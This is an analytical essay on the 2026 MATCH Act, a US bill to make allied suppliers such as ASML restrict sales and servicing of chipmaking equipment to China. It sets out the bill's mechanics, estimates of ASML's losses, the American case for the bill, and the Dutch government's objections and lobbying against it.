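The MATCH Act would compel the allies to do what negotiation has not achieved. Its full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, and members of both parties introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2026. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would work as follows:

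1. Within 60 days, American officials list the equipment and the Chinese factories to cover.
2. American diplomats ask the supplier countries to refuse licences for that equipment anywhere in China, and for any relevant item, including servicing, at the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, officials either certify that every supplier country has done so or extend American jurisdiction over the equipment of those that have not. They can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

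The list must include all immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water to produce finer patterns. SMIC uses these machines to make its best chips, but the same machines also make less advanced ones. The bill defines servicing to include remote software updates, training and advice. It exempts existing factories in China owned by foreign companies, which should protect the Samsung and SK Hynix plants but not any new ones. The law would expire after five years.

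If the Dutch government adopted the controls itself, Washington could lift its own controls on Dutch exports, but ASML would lose much the same sales either way. The bill mainly removes the ally's option of leaving, without reducing its cost or giving it a larger share of the benefit. The House text's only provision on compensation is that officials tell Congress which incentives might encourage allies to cooperate. ChinaTalk finds that the Senate version puts more emphasis on "positive incentives" but is otherwise the same in substance.

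Estimates of ASML's loss vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, close to ASML's total sales in China in 2025. JP Morgan has cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026). China's expected share of ASML's sales this year is about twice that percentage, so the bank seems to expect ASML to keep part of the Chinese market or find other buyers.

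The bill's chances improved sharply in the autumn. In July, reports said that senators would add it to the annual defence bill along with two measures on AI chips, and Chow (2026) quoted the Chinese embassy's protest in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Reiners writes that the bill still looked unlikely to pass until the news about Megaspeed and smuggled Nvidia chips. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them.

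Negotiators have softened the rule on servicing. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of facing an outright ban. As of 7 December, Congress had not voted on the package but was due to later that month.

### The American case

Sponsors of the bill argue that allied sales defeat the purpose of the American controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says gaps in the Dutch and Japanese rules let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines, which they then used to make advanced chips. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Goodlander, quotes an endorsement saying that foreign suppliers undermine American controls when they don't face the same rules.

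Under the denial standard, this argument is sound wherever the allied product can replace the American one. If American firms give up sales worth 2 and a Japanese firm makes the same sales, the group has denied nothing and has only moved money from one ally to another. The Joint Research Centre found that European and Japanese tool exports rose after the United States acted alone, which fits this account.

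Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said on 30 November that European export controls are effective and that "there is no leakage" (quoted by Chen). He may be right if leakage means illegal sales, but the American complaint is mostly about machines that ASML sold legally.

The sponsors also appeal to fairness. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim Ricketts Risch Introduce MATCH Act* argues that the present arrangement "puts American companies last" because American rules are stricter than those of close allies. ChinaTalk reports that some allied companies earn as much as 25 percent of their income from servicing tools in China. That seems too high for ASML, which earned about 25 percent of its 2025 sales from servicing and upgrades worldwide. Washington could also make the rules equal by loosening its own, which would be fair to American companies but would deny China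 less technology. The fairness argument therefore supports common rules without showing that they should be strict.

It is uncertain how much denial the limits on servicing would add. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the tools to stop working within a year without help from their makers. It doubts this, because the engineers who maintain them are mostly local and could work for the Chinese factories at higher pay. Spare parts would be harder to replace, although Chinese firms and unauthorised suppliers could provide some. For etching and deposition, which carve and add layers of material, China already has machines at or near the level it needs. Lithography is the exception. ChinaTalk thinks that if ASML's machines broke down, advanced chipmaking in China might not recover for some years.

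This supports a narrower bill than the one in Congress. Limiting only lithography machines and their parts would preserve most of the bill's denial effect. Limits on tools that China can nearly make for itself would cost Japanese and American suppliers sales and give Chinese toolmakers new customers.

### The Dutch response

The Dutch government has tried to show that it can be a reliable partner without the MATCH Act. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI and aims to rely less on China. According to Darroch, the government hoped that membership would persuade Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, reported at the time that the dispute over the bill continued.

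When the bill's prospects improved, the Dutch government opposed it more openly. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government formally rejected the bill in mid-November, citing sovereignty and economic risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, adds that the government considered such reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that, if it passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it.

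In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that it could undermine the technological lead it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026), and Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington for two days.

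### What the allies object to

Allied governments don't seem to object to denial as such. The Netherlands has kept its ban on EUV sales for seven years, and Šefčovič said that the EU shares the goal of preventing the misuse of technologies that threaten common security. That goal is narrower than Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible". Reiners writes that European governments do not share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI sector, and that the EU benefits when Chinese models compete with those of the leading American companies. An ally that fears Chinese missiles but welcomes cheap Chinese AI will see little value in restrictions beyond the first few.

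The bill's breadth is therefore a substantial objection to it. The Dutch accepted limits on the machines that only the most advanced factories need. The bill would add every immersion machine and give Washington some control over the maintenance of machines that Chinese customers have already bought. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has warned that the restrictions would speed up China's development of rival technology. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, the benefit of denial would also shrink faster than it does now.

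Sjoerdsma has also complained that Washington asks its allies for tighter controls while letting American companies sell advanced AI chips to China. "That doesn't add up," he said (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). An American official could reply that a chipmaking machine does far more for China than a chip, so it makes sense to sell the chips and withhold the machines. That answers the charge of inconsistency but not the complaint about who pays. Under such a policy, Nvidia keeps some of its Chinese revenue and the American government collects a tariff on it, while a Dutch company gives up its sales.

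The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two measures accompanying the MATCH Act, would partly address this complaint. It would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would not ban the H200, so how much of the cost the United States shares would still depend on its licensing decisions.

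Dutch ministers object most often over who decides. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," Sjoerdsma said before his trip to Washington. Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". This objection is probably sincere, and it suits a joint European position because governments with no toolmakers can support it too. But the content of the rules must matter as well, because Washington has been asking for limits on servicing since the Biden administration, and the Netherlands could have adopted them by its own choice but has not.

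ChinaTalk thinks Washington can withstand the quarrel. It argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments already accept some American jurisdiction over tools smuggled through third countries, and that a few export rules matter less to them than American threats to annex Greenland or leave NATO. It adds that European leaders believed their energy security was at stake in the Siberian pipeline dispute, whereas the MATCH Act threatens particular companies. The Dutch government would dispute that distinction, since Sjoerdsma told parliament that Europe must not fall behind in semiconductors.

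The bill is itself an attempt to coerce allies, and judging by the record of sanctions, it is more likely to succeed than most such attempts. The targets are friendly democracies, the demand is precise, and the Netherlands has given way to American pressure before. But the targets may also retaliate. Ma reports that the Dutch government would consider countermeasures together with the EU, and France's trade minister has said that "all European Union instruments remain available".

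Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law. President Trump has wanted good relations with Xi, so he might grant the Dutch request not to enforce it. ASML would then keep its Chinese customers for now, but it would have to plan for a later president who might cut them off.
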